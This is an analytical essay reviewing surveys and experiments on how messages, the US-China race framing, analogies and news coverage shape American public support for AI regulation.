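Two studies have looked for the messages most likely to move people to action. In one, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, four at a time, and choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers want more public pressure for AI rules. Their method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any message changed their minds.

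Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that more dramatic dangers can also help persuade people. The research firm had groups of conservative and liberal men and women react to messages as they heard them. It reports that the most convincing story began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face breach, and ended with future catastrophes. The breach may have helped because it had already happened. The two studies are compatible if people take a catastrophe more seriously after hearing about something familiar.

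### The race with China

Opponents of AI regulation often present AI as a race that the United States must win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Donald Trump America had to win the "AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against AI safety regulation.

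Many Americans agree that US leadership in AI is important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated its importance at least 6 out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it important for the country to lead in June 2026.

But in the Change Research poll that Swartz described, most voters still put stricter rules ahead of keeping the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations seeking protection from AI companies.

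None of these surveys measured how much the race argument reduces support for rules, because none presented it to only a random subset of respondents. An older experiment, reported in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomised messages about China, but it asked about military investment and cooperation. Most of the messages had little effect, but a warning about the dangers of an arms race led to 27% less agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The word "race" may therefore make people more cautious if the message also describes how a race could end badly.

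### How long the effects last

In most experiments on risk messages, researchers questioned people right after they had read something, so the results better reflect the effect of a day's news than of a year's coverage. Research on persuasion suggests that much of this effect would fade.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured how much written conversations with an AI model or a skilled human persuader changed people's views. At a later follow-up, the AI's effect had shrunk to about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement about jobs shrank by the same proportion, about 0.9 points would remain.

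A news story is different from a conversation, and people see many stories, so repetition could sustain an effect. To measure this, researchers would need to ask the same questions regularly and compare the answers with changes in the news. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) list the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in research on AI and public opinion.

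### Comparing AI with sandwiches, drugs, bombs and electricity

Campaigners and executives often describe AI by comparing it with something people already know. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of such comparisons, argues that they can influence how a technology develops, what governments put on their agendas and how well laws work. Each comparison also suggests a different kind of regulation:

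| Comparison | Who uses it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "An FDA for AI" | Supporters of licensing, and opponents who think drug approval is too slow | A regulator approves each product before sale |
| "Less regulated than a sandwich" | Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute | Basic standards and inspections |
| Nuclear weapons | Researchers and executives who warn of extinction | Treaties, international inspectors and limits on who may build it |
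| Electricity | Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur | Wide use, with rules for particular applications |

Comparing AI regulation with sandwich regulation suggests weaker rules than many people who use the comparison want, since new sandwiches don't need approval before they go on sale. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, by contrast, has polled Americans on testing AI like a drug.

The comparison is mainly a claim about how little AI is regulated. It could therefore increase demand for more rules, which is what YouGov measures, without making anyone want stricter rules than they did before.

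The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is a 2023 statement, signed by AI researchers and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement that July, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Neither survey included a version without the comparison, so its effect on agreement is unknown. The comparison can also increase support for faster development, because people who think of the atomic bomb may want their own country to have AI first.

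Calling AI "the new electricity" makes it sound useful and unavoidable, and directs attention to how people use it. But governments regulate electricity extensively. They set wiring standards, oversee power companies and, in many places, control their prices.

Little research has measured how these comparisons affect support for AI rules. Several polls have compared AI oversight with drug approval, but none showed the comparison to only a random subset of respondents.

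Research on other subjects is also inconclusive. In 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that people were more likely to recommend tougher policing after reading about crime described as a "beast" than as a "virus". Gerard Steen and colleagues later repeated the test and found no such effect. In a food experiment, 480 Americans read about meat grown from animal cells. Those who saw it described as "high tech" had more negative attitudes towards it than those who read about its benefits to society or its similarity to ordinary meat.

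### Whether the news inflates or suppresses demand

Adam Thierer, who opposed an "FDA for AI", has warned that fear is producing proposals that would stifle useful inventions. If alarming news causes that fear, the public may want more AI regulation than the danger justifies. Other critics complain that reporters rely too much on companies and so give people too little reason to want rules. Both views could be partly right, because coverage varies between outlets and over time.

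The experiments support the first claim to a limited extent, since negative messages do increase demand. But no single message comes close to explaining the 22-point rise in YouGov's polls between 2023 and 2026. Suppose a news story reaches half of all adults, has the same effect as the pessimistic statement about jobs, and keeps 14% of that effect. It would raise national support by

0.5 × 6.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.5 points.

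About 47 such stories would produce the whole rise if each added its full effect to the previous ones. There were certainly more than 47 alarming stories in three years, so the news could have had a large cumulative effect. But people who have read the first 20 will probably learn little from the next one.

The high support in control groups doesn't refute the claim either, because the 64% who wanted intervention without reading a statement had already seen years of AI news. Researchers can't recruit a control group that has never heard of AI, so the experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who have already seen such news.

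The number of stories also doesn't seem to matter most. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent warnings about extinction. Searches rose in late August 2025, when many news outlets reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. One identifiable victim may have prompted more people to look up regulation than many general warnings did. But people who search for regulation don't necessarily support it, and other news that month could have contributed to the rise.

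The evidence that industry-led coverage reduces demand for regulation is weaker. Positive messages reduced support for intervention by 2.6 points in one experiment and had no clear effect in the other two. Americans also remain worried about AI despite all the news about new products. *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a survey in which 36% of voters called AI a big threat, 35% called it concerning and only 8% called it exciting.

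News about AI products could still affect how important regulation seems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked the use of AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. If most AI stories are about new products, people may support rules when a pollster asks but rarely think about them otherwise.

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a balanced statement combining the optimistic and pessimistic arguments raised demand for intervention by 4 points, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1). If news stories work the same way, even balanced reporting would slightly increase demand for AI rules.
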